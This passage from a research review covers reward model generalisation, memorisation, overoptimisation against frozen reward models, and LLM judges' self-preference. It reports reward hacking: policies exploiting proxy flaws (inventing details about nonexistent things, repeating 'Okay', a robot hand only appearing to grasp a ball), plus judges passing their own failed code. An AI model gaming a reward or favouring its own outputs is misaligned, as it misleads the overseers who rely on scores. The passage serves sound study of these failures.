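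Most of these gains come from reducing the damage done by the teacher's mistakes, and anchoring barely reduced the loss from changing datasets. The anchored student's 61.2% on Anthropic Helpful is almost the same as the 61.0% the same model scored after training on HelpSteer3's true labels, and it is still 11 points below the model trained on Anthropic Helpful. On unfamiliar datasets, ordinary students scored on average 6.37 points below a model trained on the dataset in question, anchored students 5.45 points below, and models trained on another dataset's true labels 5.22 points below.

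The method also failed in one case. A Qwen student trained on HelpSteer3 improved slightly on HelpSteer3 itself and by 4.7 points on UltraFeedback, but it scored 56.8% on Anthropic Helpful, below its much smaller teacher's 59.4%. Changing the strength of the anchoring or the layer it applied to did not help. Even the large Qwen model trained on HelpSteer3's true labels scored only 58.4% on Anthropic Helpful. In this case, learning HelpSteer3 better does not seem to have helped the model predict Anthropic's labels, which would be expected if the two datasets reward partly different things.

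### Rewards taken from a policy

The type of judge can also affect how well its training transfers. DPO trains a policy directly on preference pairs, without building a reward model. A reward can still be calculated afterwards by comparing the trained policy with the model it started from, using the log-ratio formula that Christian and colleagues applied to Gemma and Llama. A response gets a high score if DPO training made the policy more likely to write it. In theory, with enough data, this implicit reward is equivalent to an ordinary reward model. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, trained both kinds of judge on the same preference data, using three base models with 2 or 7 billion parameters.

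On new pairs from the training dataset, neither the ordinary reward model nor DPO's implicit reward was clearly better, and the ordinary model won 52% of the comparisons. On other datasets, the ordinary model won more than 90% of the comparisons, and the implicit reward's accuracy was 3% lower on average and 7% lower at worst. One conjecture is that DPO's task is harder because the model must learn to write good answers as well as recognise them.

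The gap also affected training. After each judge labelled new answers for two further rounds of DPO, the policy trained with the ordinary reward model had a 13.9% win rate against GPT-4, and the policy trained with the other judge had 11.1%. Two judges can therefore fit the same ratings equally well and still disagree about unfamiliar answers. Eisenstein and colleagues found much the same with reward models that differed only in their random seeds.

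### What a reward model memorises

These results don't show what a reward model learns from one dataset that fails to help on another. To find out, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, trained the same reward model many times on different parts of a dataset. They did this with PRISM, the source of the South African president example, and with the English part of Community Alignment, a larger dataset in which users in India and the United States chose among four answers from a single model.

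For each dataset, they trained 25 reward models on Llama 3.2 1B. Each preference pair appeared in the training data of 20 models and was left out for the other five. All of a user's pairs stayed together, so a model could not learn a user's tastes from one pair and apply them to another that had been left out. The memorisation score for a pair is then

average P(labelled winner), pair in training − average P(labelled winner), pair left out

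If models trained on a pair give its winner a probability of 90%, and models not trained on it give 40%, the score is 0.5. Most pairs scored close to zero because the models got them right whether or not they had been trained on them. The researchers then used a small neural network to find which features of a pair predicted its score.

One strong predictor was how much the user had preferred the winner. In PRISM, users rated every answer from 1 to 100. The models became very confident about pairs with a wide gap between the ratings, but only if they had trained on them. On pairs they had not seen, the size of the gap made little difference to their confidence except at the extremes. Verhoeven and colleagues call this a misallocation because they think a reward model should apply general rules to obvious cases and save memorisation for difficult ones. The training method used on PRISM may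 have contributed, because it explicitly trained the models to produce larger score differences for pairs with wider rating gaps. But the pattern also appeared in Community Alignment, where the training method did not do this.

In PRISM, the strongest predictor was which language models had written the two answers. The reward models weren't given this information, so they must have inferred it from style. They ranked the 21 language models much as the users did, and on unseen pairs they tended to favour answers from the popular ones. When a user had preferred an answer from an unpopular model, the reward models usually had to memorise that pair to get it right. Recognising a language model's style helps predict PRISM's labels because some of the language models were better than others. It would help much less on a dataset with different models, and not at all on one where a single model wrote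 every answer.

Similarly, the reward models generally gave higher scores to longer answers and to answers that did what the user asked, but memorised many of the exceptions, such as a refusal or a one-word reply that a user had preferred. This may explain why a judge can look accurate on its training data and still rely on crude rules for other data.

Each pair was left out only five times, so its score is a rough estimate, and the features explained only a third to two-fifths of the variation in those scores. The findings are also correlations, so they don't prove that any feature caused the memorisation. The researchers trained the models for three passes through the data, although accuracy on new pairs was highest after one. The extra passes probably increased memorisation. A smaller set of runs with a 3-billion-parameter model on PRISM gave very similar results, but that model is still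 far smaller than the reward models that leading developers use.

### Quirks and different preferences

In Community Alignment, the reward models did much worse on unseen pairs from users with no more than a secondary education. Verhoeven and colleagues noticed that nearly all these users had joined in a second wave of recruitment, which aimed to include more people with less education. They found no difference in the users' English or topics, and treat the result as an artefact of how the dataset was built.

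But perhaps people with less education prefer different answers. In that case, the reward models had learned the majority's preferences and failed to predict a minority's. The data are not enough to distinguish the two explanations, because recruitment wave and education overlap almost completely.

The same ambiguity affects any test that moves a judge from one group's ratings to another's. If the judge disagrees with the new raters, it may have learned a quirk, meaning a rule that fits its training labels only because of how the dataset was built, or the new raters may have different tastes, as the two publishers' editors did. One way to define the difference is by how the original raters would judge the new answers. If they would disagree with the judge, it has learned a quirk, and if they would agree with it, the two groups' tastes differ.

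Some experiments avoid the problem by keeping the right answer fixed. Translating a pair of summaries into French does not change which is better, and a history question has the same answer whatever the judge trained on. The models tested by LeVine and colleagues and by Clymer and colleagues therefore lost accuracy mostly because they failed to generalise. Such tests are only possible where somebody can be sure of the answer, which excludes most of what people ask chatbots to write and nearly all creative writing.

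Lin and colleagues trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles that the same labellers had compared. The implicit reward again did worse than the ordinary reward model. Both used the same labels, so a difference in the labellers' taste cannot explain why one transferred better. In another test, the researchers kept UltraFeedback's prompts and labelling procedure, with GPT-4 as the labeller, and replaced only the answers with ones from a newer model. The implicit reward did worse there too.

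In the translation study, the biomedical raters used nearly the same error scheme as WMT's raters but were different people, and 66% of the errors they marked concerned fluency, compared with 47% in WMT. The 1,000 extra ratings improved COMET, but the gain could have come from fitting it to medical translations, to these raters' habits, or to both.

Le and colleagues' datasets differ in almost every way. The preferred answers average 389 tokens in HelpSteer3 and 56 in Anthropic Helpful. HelpSteer3 combines graded ratings from several people, Anthropic's labels are simple choices between two answers, and UltraFeedback's labels come from GPT-4 rather than people. The researchers say they cannot separate these causes. A simple preference for longer answers is unlikely to explain the gaps in helpfulness, because the preferred answer is the longer one in 56% to 59% of pairs in all three datasets.

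Training on Anthropic Harmless gave excellent accuracy on PKU-SafeRLHF, but training on PKU-SafeRLHF gave poor accuracy on Anthropic Harmless. It seems more likely that the model learned too narrow a rule from PKU-SafeRLHF, whose pairs mostly contrast a safer answer with a less safe one, than that the two groups of raters simply disagreed about what is harmful. Such disagreement would be expected to reduce accuracy in both directions. This evidence is not conclusive, because the two test sets also contain different kinds of pairs, and the raters might agree on one kind and disagree on the other.

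A direct test would be to have one dataset's raters label another dataset's answers. For example, HelpSteer3's raters could label the Anthropic Helpful pairs. The HelpSteer3 model matches Anthropic's own labels 61% of the time, compared with nearly 80% for labels in its own dataset. If it matched the new labels nearly 80% of the time, most of the drop would come from a difference in preferences. If it still matched only about 61%, the model would have failed to learn what its own raters wanted. None of these studies collected such labels, although a few hundred pairs would be enough to distinguish the two outcomes.

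## Judges facing newer models and outputs optimised against them

After training, a judge has to score answers from stronger models and from policies trained on its own scores. To measure how well it scores them, researchers need a standard of quality that is the same for old and new answers, which the comparisons between preference datasets lacked. Researchers have kept this standard constant by using questions with known answers or by having one large reward model label all the answers.

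### Answers from newer models

In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained LLM judges on answers from weaker, mostly older models and tested them on answers from stronger, mostly newer ones. The questions came from DeepScaleR (40,000 olympiad-style mathematics problems) and MMLU-Pro (12,000 multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects).

Nine open models answered each question 20 times. In mathematics, the four models that the researchers called weak were right 17% to 26% of the time, and the five they called strong were right 42% to 50% of the time. Every pair that a judge saw contained one right and one wrong answer from the same model, so recognising a model's style did not help the judge choose between them.

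The base models for the judges were Llama 3.1 8B, Ministral 8B and Mistral Small 24B. For each training pair, GPT-4o wrote several verdicts with reasoning. Supervised fine-tuning taught the judge to imitate the correct verdicts, DPO taught it to prefer correct verdicts to incorrect ones, and a third method combined the two.

A judge got credit for a pair only if it picked the right answer both when that answer came first and when it came second. Random guessing would score 25%, and always picking the first answer would score zero. The table gives the results on new mathematics problems for the Llama judge trained with DPO.

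| Judge | Weak models' answers | Strong models' answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before training as a judge | 30.8% | 27.8% |
| Trained on weak models' answers | 39.4% | 33.9% |
| Trained on strong models' answers | 39.6% | 40.9% |

Singh and colleagues define four measures from such figures. J_w and J_s are the judges trained on weak and strong models' answers, and A_w and A_s are a judge's accuracy on weak and strong models' answers. The last column gives the range over all nine combinations of base model and training recipe.

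| Measure | Definition | Llama with DPO | All nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future-proofing | A_s(J_w) − A_w(J_w) | 33.9 − 39.4 = −5.5 | −6.2 to −0.9 |
| Refresh advantage | A_s(J_s) − A_s(J_w) | 40.9 − 33.9 = 7.0 | 0.3 to 7.6 |
| Backward compatibility | A_w(J_s) − A_w(J_w) | 39.6 − 39.4 = 0.2 | −3.3 to 2.1 |
| Compatibility shift | A_w(J_s) − A_s(J_s) | 39.6 − 40.9 = −1.3 | −3.4 to 1.9 |

All nine judges trained on weak models' answers were less accurate on strong models' answers. Each pair has a right answer, so the lower accuracy reflects errors rather than differences in taste.

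Strong models' answers may be harder to judge, perhaps because their mistakes are subtler, so the error need not come from outdated training data. Before any training as judges, the base models scored 2.7 to 4.7 points lower on the strong models' answers, even though both test sets used the same questions. In four of the nine cases, the trained judge's score dropped less than its base model's.

The refresh advantage avoids this problem because it compares two judges on the same answers, and it was positive in all nine cases. Training on strong models' answers lowered accuracy on weak models' answers in six cases, which would not be expected if the strong models' answers were just better training material. The refresh advantage minus backward compatibility measures how much more the newer training data helped on strong models' answers than on weak ones, and it ranged from 2.2 to 8.8 points.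 Judges trained on strong models' answers also did worse on weak models' answers than on strong ones in eight of the nine cases, even though the base models had been more accurate on the weak ones. The training data therefore clearly affected which answers the judges could assess.

The effect was smaller on MMLU-Pro, where judges trained on weak models' answers lost 0.1 to 1.8 points when judging those of strong models. Each test set had 2,500 pairs, so a difference of about a point may be noise.

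### New questions and extra training

Judges also lost accuracy on new questions. Singh and colleagues compared judges' accuracy on training-set problems, with newly sampled answers, against their accuracy on problems they had never seen. The Mistral judge trained with both recipes on strong models' answers lost the most, scoring 81.3% on familiar problems and 71.1% on new ones. Before training, the same base model scored about the same on both sets, so the new problems were not much harder. The judge had probably learned some solutions during training, which helps only if the same questions come up again.

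Singh and colleagues tested a cheaper alternative to training a new judge, which was to update an old one with some extra training on newer answers. They trained each of the three DPO judges for one more pass on the strong models' answers. Accuracy on such answers rose by 3.3 points for the Llama judge, 0.7 for the Mistral judge and not at all for the Ministral judge. Training from scratch on the same kind of answers had given gains of 7.0, 4.4 and 4.3 points. Singh and colleagues conclude that training from scratch has little advantage over an update, but their accuracy figures show an advantage of about 4 points for all three judges. The update was much shorter, though, and a longer one might have done better.

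The experiment only simulates the passage of time. All nine models came out between June 2024 and March 2025, and one of the weak models is newer than two of the strong ones. The results therefore show what happens when answers get better, which may differ from what happens when writing styles change.

### Training against a frozen reward model

Developers release new models without regard to any particular judge, but training a policy with a reward model pushes the policy towards answers that the reward model overrates.

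Suppose that the answers in a preference dataset run from 50 to 300 words, and that the longer one is usually better. The labels don't show whether 2,000 words would be better still, but a reward model trained on this dataset will score a 2,000-word answer anyway. A score that is too low does little harm, because training won't push the policy towards such answers, but a score that is too high makes long answers more common. Reinforcement learning therefore pushes the policy towards answers that the reward model overestimates, and these are easiest to find where there were no labels to correct the score.

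Leike and colleagues reproduced an early example from a 2018 study by Ibarz and others. The researchers froze a reward model that had finished training on an Atari game and used it to train a new agent from scratch. The agent's score from the reward model kept rising, while its actual game score fell sharply. The game computes its score by fixed rules, so the drop shows that the agent was playing worse.

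This kind of overoptimisation can happen whenever a policy can produce outputs that the judge overrates, even if the policy does not represent the judge or intend to deceive it.

### Measuring overoptimisation with a gold model

A chatbot's answers have no equivalent of a game score, and asking people to rate them at every stage of training would be very expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore replaced the human labellers with a 6-billion-parameter reward model that OpenAI had trained on human preferences. They called it the gold model.

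The gold model scored pairs of answers from a policy and always labelled the higher-scoring one as the winner. The researchers made 100,000 such comparisons, kept a tenth for testing, and trained smaller reward models, called proxies, on the rest. The proxies had 3 million to 3 billion parameters. The researchers then optimised a policy against a proxy and tracked how the gold model scored the results.

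In this design, the gold model judges both the training answers and the new ones. If the proxy judges a new answer differently, it has failed to learn the gold model's standard.

To measure how far optimisation had moved the policy, the researchers used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the starting policy. For one prompt, it is

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ_y π(y | x) log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

where π₀ is the starting policy and π the optimised one. It is the average, over the optimised policy's answers, of the logarithm of how much more likely each answer has become. If a policy always gives an answer that it used to give 1% of the time, the divergence is log 100, or about 4.6.

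Picking the top-scoring answer in best-of-n sampling changes the distribution of answers users see, even though the policy stays the same. The divergence from the policy's own distribution is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 3.2 for the best of 64 answers and 5.9 for the best of 1,000.

Gao and colleagues found that simple curves fit the gold score well when they plotted it against d, the square root of the KL divergence:

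best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

R is the gain in gold score over the starting policy. The constants α and β depend on the proxy and the optimisation method. In both formulas, α sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and β sets how strongly it bends back down.

For example, if α is 1 and β is 0.2, the best-of-n curve peaks at d = 2.5 with a gain of 1.25, which corresponds to picking the best of about 1,400 answers. The gain would fall back to zero at d = 5, but that would take about 200 billion answers, so a user of best-of-n sampling would see only the start of the decline. Reinforcement learning can move a policy much further than best-of-n sampling does.

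The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Distances for best-of-n and reinforcement learning aren't comparable, because reinforcement learning moves much further for the same improvement. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits methods such as DPO, using win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of a gold score.

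### Why the gold score falls

Proxy scores can overstate an improvement even on familiar answers. Suppose a proxy's score is the gold score plus random noise. Picking the answers with the highest proxy scores then selects for upward noise as well as quality. If the noise has a third of the variance of the gold score, each extra point of proxy score corresponds to 0.75 extra points of gold score on average.

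Noise of this kind alone would make the gold score rise too slowly, but would never make it fall. The score did fall, so Gao and colleagues conclude that noise was not the only cause. They expect most of the decline, and most of β, to come from answers outside the proxy's training distribution, where features such as length stop predicting quality. Their experiments fit this explanation, but they did not test it by changing which answers the proxy learned from.

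The decline was weaker for larger proxies, since β fell smoothly as proxy size increased. More preference data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Using four times as much data raised the gold score substantially, but training on the same data four times made no difference to it. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues did not find an explicit law for how the amount of data changes the curves.

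The larger of the two policy sizes tested did not overoptimise more. The policy with 6 billion parameters started with a better gold score than the one with 1.2 billion and gained less from training, but both policies' gold scores peaked at almost the same distance from their starting points.

They also found that penalising drift from the starting policy worked much like stopping training early. The penalty slowed the drift, but at any given distance from the starting policy, the gold score was no better than without the penalty. They warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

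### How the exploited flaws depend on the reward model

In a newer experiment, reported in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained small policies and proxies built on Qwen3 and Llama 3.2, using a drift penalty throughout. The gold score was the average from two 8-billion-parameter reward models, one built on Qwen and the other on Llama. After 600 training steps, the proxy scores were still rising, but the gold score had levelled off instead of collapsing.

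To measure how much of the improvement was real, they calculated

unbacked share = 1 − (gain in gold score) / (gain in proxy score)

with both scores in standard deviations of the starting policies' scores. A share of zero means that the gold score rose as much as the proxy score, and a share above 1 means that the gold score fell. The results were between 0.41 and 0.66. In the worst case, each point gained on the proxy brought only about a third of a point of gold score.

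The researchers then tested the policies on factual questions and on questions about things that do not exist, such as made-up laws and novels. An honest answer about made-up things would be that the policy cannot verify them.

| Policy | Reward model used in training | Unbacked share | Factual questions left unanswered | Invented details about nonexistent things |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | None yet | – | 10% | 83% |
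| Qwen | Qwen | 0.41 | 10% | 97% |
| Qwen | Llama | 0.43 | 67% | 17% |
| Llama | None yet | – | 21% | 95% |
| Llama | Qwen | 0.61 | 10% | 100% |
| Llama | Llama | 0.66 | 98% | 30% |

Policies trained with the Qwen reward model made things up even more often than before. Those trained with the Llama reward model mostly stopped answering factual questions and typically explained how to look up the answer instead. Such questions were rare in the reward models' training prompts, so the training labels gave little guidance about them.

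Both reward models were 79.8% accurate on new pairs from their training distribution, and the same gold models had labelled their data. Their accuracy did not indicate how differently they would shape a policy. The difference may have come from their base models, as with Christian and colleagues' reward models, but the amount of training may also have caused it. To match the accuracies, the researchers trained the Qwen reward model on 3,000 pairs and the Llama one on 20,000.

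Sometimes quality falls instead of levelling off. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, trained a much larger policy, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, to act as a clinical counsellor. Its reward model had learned from psychologists' preferences. Over 200 steps, the reward rose steadily, but the policy's score on MindEval, a benchmark of mental health conversations, peaked at 3.69 and then fell to 3.37.

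The share of replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost zero to about 60%. One such reply is fine, and the reward model scored each reply separately, so it could not penalise the repetition across conversations. When the researchers trained on whole conversations, with the policy's earlier replies included in the reward model's input, the benchmark score still rose and then fell. In a separate run on short stories, almost every story ended up containing the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

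### Retraining on fresh outputs

One remedy is to collect labels for the policy's new answers and retrain the reward model. Leike and colleagues recommended doing this continuously, so that people could spot and correct exploits while the agent was still learning.

Gao and colleagues used their reinforcement learning curve to predict how much this would help. Suppose that a policy travels a total distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each round. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, the total gain is

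k × (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)) = d(α − β log d + β log k)

Retraining therefore adds βd log k to the gold score. Going from one round to two adds as much as going from two to four, so each extra round adds less than the last. The formula must also fail eventually, since it predicts unlimited gains as the number of rounds grows.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested retraining the reward model over four rounds. In each round, the latest policy answered 1,000 instructions, a gold model labelled the answers, and the researchers trained a new reward model and optimised a policy against it. The policy had 410 million parameters, most of the reward models had 70 million, and the gold model had 7 billion.

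Retraining helped a great deal. In the first round, the gold score dropped below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round it stayed positive even at high divergence, and the proxy and gold scores were much closer together. But the improvement slowed after the third round, and some overoptimisation remained with every version of the method. The distributions of proxy and gold scores also moved apart again late in each round, as the policy's answers became less like those the latest reward model was trained on.

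The best version trained each new reward model on the data from all the rounds so far. By the end, that gave it four times as much data, which would help by itself. A version that used only the latest round's data is a better test of the training distribution. Its fourth reward model had labels for the same number of instructions as the first, from the same gold model, but for answers from a later policy. It still did much better than the first at preventing the collapse. This supports Gao and colleagues' explanation, because the main change was which answers the reward model learned from.

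Results also depended on which policy each round started from, and restarting from the original policy every time was the most reliable choice. When training instead continued from the previous round's policy, the policy overoptimised again in the second round and never recovered, even with a newly trained reward model.

Baldo and colleagues had less success with a single round of retraining. During an earlier run, a language model had listed 20 behaviours that the reward model seemed to encourage. The team built about 15,000 new pairs in which the winner showed none of these behaviours and the loser showed at least one, and added them to the original 30,000 or so. The policy's reward again increased while its benchmark score rose and then fell, and most of the exploits it found were new.

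The retrained reward model was 78.6% accurate on test pairs, compared with 78.5% for the original, so test accuracy was again little help in predicting how well either would stand up to optimisation. The experiment is a narrower test than Wolf and colleagues' because psychologists did not label the new pairs. The preferred answers in those pairs were ones the old reward model already scored highly, so some of its other mistakes may have carried over.

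Baldo and colleagues got better results by correcting the reward during training. Every five steps, a language model looked for new exploits and wrote penalties for them, and a second model applied the penalties to each answer. The final MindEval score was 3.80, compared with 3.37 without penalties. Wang and colleagues tried random checks, which replaced the proxy score with the gold score for some answers and penalised the policy if the proxy had overrated them. With the expected penalty held constant, checking 20% of answers instead of 2% raised the policy's win rate by about 4 points, according to LLM judges. Both methods need another judge that is better than the reward model at spotting its mistakes.

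### The gold model is also a learned judge

A reward model is called "gold" only because researchers choose to treat its scores as the truth. It still has its own training distribution, and optimisation can move answers outside that distribution too.

Gold models are usually much larger than the proxies. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that this difference imitates the real situation, in which human preferences are too complex for a reward model to capture fully. A larger gold model is harder to copy, but its scores can still be wrong.

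If the gold model and the proxy make the same mistakes, a policy can exploit them while both scores rise, and the experiment won't detect the damage. This is plausible because the proxy learned from the gold model's labels and may have a similar base model. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their setup leaves out mismatches between the labels and what people want. They mention a robot hand, trained on human feedback, that learned to position itself so that it only appeared to grasp a ball. A gold model trained on those people's labels could also have scored this behaviour highly.

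A gold model might also make the opposite mistake and give low scores to good answers merely because they are unfamiliar, in which case the curves would exaggerate the decline. The curves show how far a proxy departs from the gold model, and the gold score may not peak where people would stop preferring the answers.

Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.925 between their two gold models' scores on answers from before optimisation, and LLM judges from two unrelated families agreed with the gold labels on 85% to 87% of pairs. These checks make it less likely that the results come from a quirk of one base model. But both gold models come from the same developer's series, so they may share training data, and agreement on ordinary answers doesn't guarantee agreement on heavily optimised ones. Baldo and colleagues' benchmark has a similar limitation because language models grade it, although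 scores from a second grading model also fell, from 3.85 to 3.54.

The Atari run and the study by Singh and colleagues do not have this weakness, because a game's rules or an answer key determined which results were correct. They show that a learned judge can fail on answers unlike those it was trained on, even when the standard stays the same. For advice, counselling and other open-ended writing, the evidence that optimising against a judge lowers quality comes mainly from other learned judges.

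## Whether LLM judges favour text that resembles their own

A judge that can undervalue a good answer because it is unfamiliar may also overvalue a familiar one. An LLM judge's own text should be the most familiar to it, followed by text from closely related models, so most of the evidence comes from judges rating their own outputs or those of related models. If a judge rewards familiarity, its scores partly reflect how close a text is to its training distribution.

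Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own output higher than other output of the same quality. Same-family preference is the same tendency towards output from related models, as when one Qwen model judges another's output.

### Why a raw preference proves nothing

An LLM judge that ranks its own answers first may be right, since any fair judge would prefer those answers if they were the best.

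Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) showed in *Who Judges Matters* that this can badly distort a measurement. They had one judge from each of four families of open models compare all four families' answers to 194 prompts. Each judge saw every pair of answers in both orders, which gave 9,312 verdicts in total. No judge saw its own answers. In the table, support is the share of comparisons that a family won, with a tie counting as half.

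| Family | Support from its own judge | That judge's average support for the other families | Average support from the other three judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 46.0% | 54.4% |
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 48.6% | 50.9% |
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 48.6% | 45.9% |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 50.1% | 42.1% |

The Qwen and Yi judges each supported their own family 7.6 points more than the other three judges did. Comparing each judge's support for its own family with its support for the other families hides this similarity. By that measure, the Qwen judge favoured Qwen by 16 points and the Yi judge showed no such gap, which makes only Qwen look biased. The difference arises because Qwen's answers did best overall and Yi's did worst, and the other three judges also rated Qwen's answers higher than Yi's.

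The reason is clear if support is split into parts:

P(j, c) = ½ + b_c + γ_jc

Here P(j, c) is judge j's support for family c, b_c is the family's general strength, and γ_jc is the extra support that this judge gives it. With four families, comparing a judge's support for its own family f with its support for the others gives 4/3 × (b_f + γ_ff), which mixes strength with bias. Comparing different judges' support for the same family cancels the strength and leaves 4/3 × γ_ff. The uncorrected measure correlated at 0.95 with the families' strength. After the correction, judges from all four families still favoured their own family, by an average of 6.7 points.

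This correction uses the other judges as the standard, and they might be wrong. As a check, two people labelled 400 pairs without knowing which models had written the answers. Adding their verdicts to a regression on the pairs where they agreed left the same-family effect almost unchanged. The two agreed on only two-thirds of the pairs, so they could have missed small differences in quality.

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, describe an earlier study that looked only at cases where the judge's own output was objectively worse (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025, *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*). The judges still tended to favour their own output. Quality cannot explain that preference. Familiarity might, but the judges may also have failed to notice what made the other output better.

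### Recognition or predictability

A judge may favour its own writing because it recognises it, or it may favour any text that it can predict easily, which would usually include its own.

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) showed GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 pairs of news article summaries, one written by the model itself and the other by another model or a person. They asked each model which summary was better and, in a separate prompt, which one it had written.

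All three models tended to prefer their own summaries. The researchers had no human ratings to compare with, but the models' judgements can be compared with each other. If GPT-4 and Llama 2 judged the same pairs of summaries alike, with one summary written by each, GPT-4's average confidence in its own summaries and Llama 2's average confidence in its own would add up to 100%. The total was higher for every pairing of models, so at least one model in each pairing overrated its own summaries.

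GPT-4 picked out its own summaries 73.5% of the time. After fine-tuning on examples from 500 articles, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 picked out theirs more than 90% of the time. Among the fine-tuned versions, the better a model was at recognising its own summaries, the more it preferred them. Versions trained on unrelated tasks, such as counting vowels, followed the same trend.

Panickssery and colleagues say this correlation does not prove that recognition causes the preference. One difficulty is that models fine-tuned to pick their own summary out of a pair may have kept picking it when asked which summary was better. In a test that needed no fine-tuning, the researchers labelled each summary with its author and then swapped the labels. GPT-4's and GPT-3.5's preferences followed the labels on one news dataset but not clearly on the other.

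The rival explanation comes from Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*. They used 33,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena in which people had voted between two models' answers, and asked eight of those models to judge the same pairs. Their bias score is

share of the judge's wins in the human vote that it agrees with − share of its losses that it agrees with

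GPT-4 had the highest score. It agreed with 94.5% of the votes for its own answers and 42.5% of the votes against them, a difference of 0.52.

That score is weaker evidence of bias than it seems, because comparing a judge with human votes does not fully remove the effect of quality when one model usually wins. People preferred GPT-4's answer in 1,960 of 2,238 comparisons, or 88%. Suppose that its answer was really better 95% of the time and that 8% of human votes were mistakes. People would then vote for GPT-4 88% of the time, but 62% of the votes against it would be mistakes. A perfect judge would agree with almost all the votes for GPT-4 but only 38% of the votes against it, giving the judge a bias score of 0.62.

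To test the role of predictability, Wataoka and colleagues calculated each answer's perplexity to the judge. Four of the six open models they tested favoured low-perplexity answers more strongly than people did. When the gap in perplexity was similar, those four models' preferences changed little whether or not the pair included the judge's own answer. The researchers concluded that judges favour their own text because it is familiar, and that authorship itself may not matter. They later found the same preference for low perplexity in versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3. But they could not calculate perplexity for GPT-4, which had the largest bias score, so the explanation remains untested on that model.

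If a judge prefers its own text because it finds that text predictable, it should also favour other models' text that it finds equally predictable, and telling it who wrote a text should make no difference. If it prefers its own text because it recognises it, authorship labels should matter, and a related model's text should benefit only when the judge mistakes that text for its own.

### Text from related models

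The same-family results fit the predictability explanation well. Awuni and colleagues recorded the average log-probability each judge gave to the tokens in the first 400 characters of an answer. The average was −0.69 for answers from the judge's own family and −1.38 for the rest, which correspond to typical token probabilities of about 50% and 25%.

They then added this measure to a regression that already accounted for the families' strength, the length of the answers and several other features. Before the addition, coming from the judge's family multiplied an answer's odds of support by 1.35. Adding the measure reduced this to 1.12, a 61% drop on the regression's log scale (from 0.299 to 0.116). More predictable answers also received more support in general, but a measure of how similar the judge's and the candidate's texts were in style and meaning did not predict support.

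The remaining 39% need not have a separate cause, because the opening 400 characters are only a rough guide to how predictable a long answer is. A better measurement might have accounted for more of the effect.

In 55% of pairs, the judge picked a different winner when the order of the answers was swapped. The researchers counted these pairs as ties, which removed any same-family preference in them from the results. Among pairs with a consistent winner, the same-family preference was 21 points, but this is not a corrected estimate, because some judges supplied far more of those pairs than others.

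### Mistakes that a program can check

The clearest way to separate bias from quality is to look only at outputs known to be wrong. Pombal and colleagues did this with 12 models, each judging outputs from all 12. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, the judges predicted whether a program would pass each test. On IFEval, they checked whether a text followed instructions such as "no commas". Software provided the right answers for both.

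The researchers looked at the tests and instructions that an output had failed, and counted how often a judge marked them as passed. They then calculated

self-preference ratio = false passes for the judge's own outputs / average false passes for unrelated models' outputs

with both counts expressed as rates. A judge that is lenient towards everyone has a ratio of 1, so leniency does not count as self-preference.

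GPT-5 wrongly judged that its own programs had passed 38% of the tests they failed, 20 times the 1.9% rate for unrelated models' programs. Part of this gap could arise because a strong programmer's mistakes are harder to spot. But when the researchers compared GPT-5 with one similarly capable model at a time, using only tests that both models' programs had failed, GPT-5 was still 5 to 12 times as likely to pass its own program.

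Other judges showed much less bias. On IFEval, most ratios could not be distinguished from 1, the value for no bias. HealthBench is a set of medical conversations for which a panel of language models supplied the reference verdicts. On it, Llama 4 Maverick had a ratio of 0.71, meaning it judged its own outputs more harshly than those of other models.

To test the two explanations, Pombal and colleagues recalculated the ratio for nine open models in three ways. One used only the quarter of outputs with the lowest perplexity under the judge. The other two split the judge's own outputs by whether the judge identified them as its own when prompted.

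| Benchmark | Lowest-perplexity quarter | Judge claimed its own output | Judge did not claim its own output |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | 1.48 | 1.88 | 0.72 |
| HealthBench | 1.03 | 1.01 | 0.78 |
| IFEval | 0.94 | 1.16 | 1.09 |

If predictability were the full explanation, the ratio should be close to 1 among outputs about equally predictable. This was roughly true on HealthBench and IFEval but not on LiveCodeBench, where judges were still about 50% more likely to pass their own failed tests. However, the comparison is coarse because a quarter of all the outputs covers a range of perplexities, and a judge's own outputs may still be the most predictable within it.

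The results for recognition look stronger, at least for code, but the favourable judgement could be causing the apparent recognition, since a judge that thinks a program is correct may be more likely to say that it wrote it. A judge could also favour its own code for a reason that involves neither recognition nor predictability. If a model misunderstands a problem when writing a program, it may misunderstand the problem in the same way when judging, and so expect the wrong output.

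### Judging a selection instead of a text

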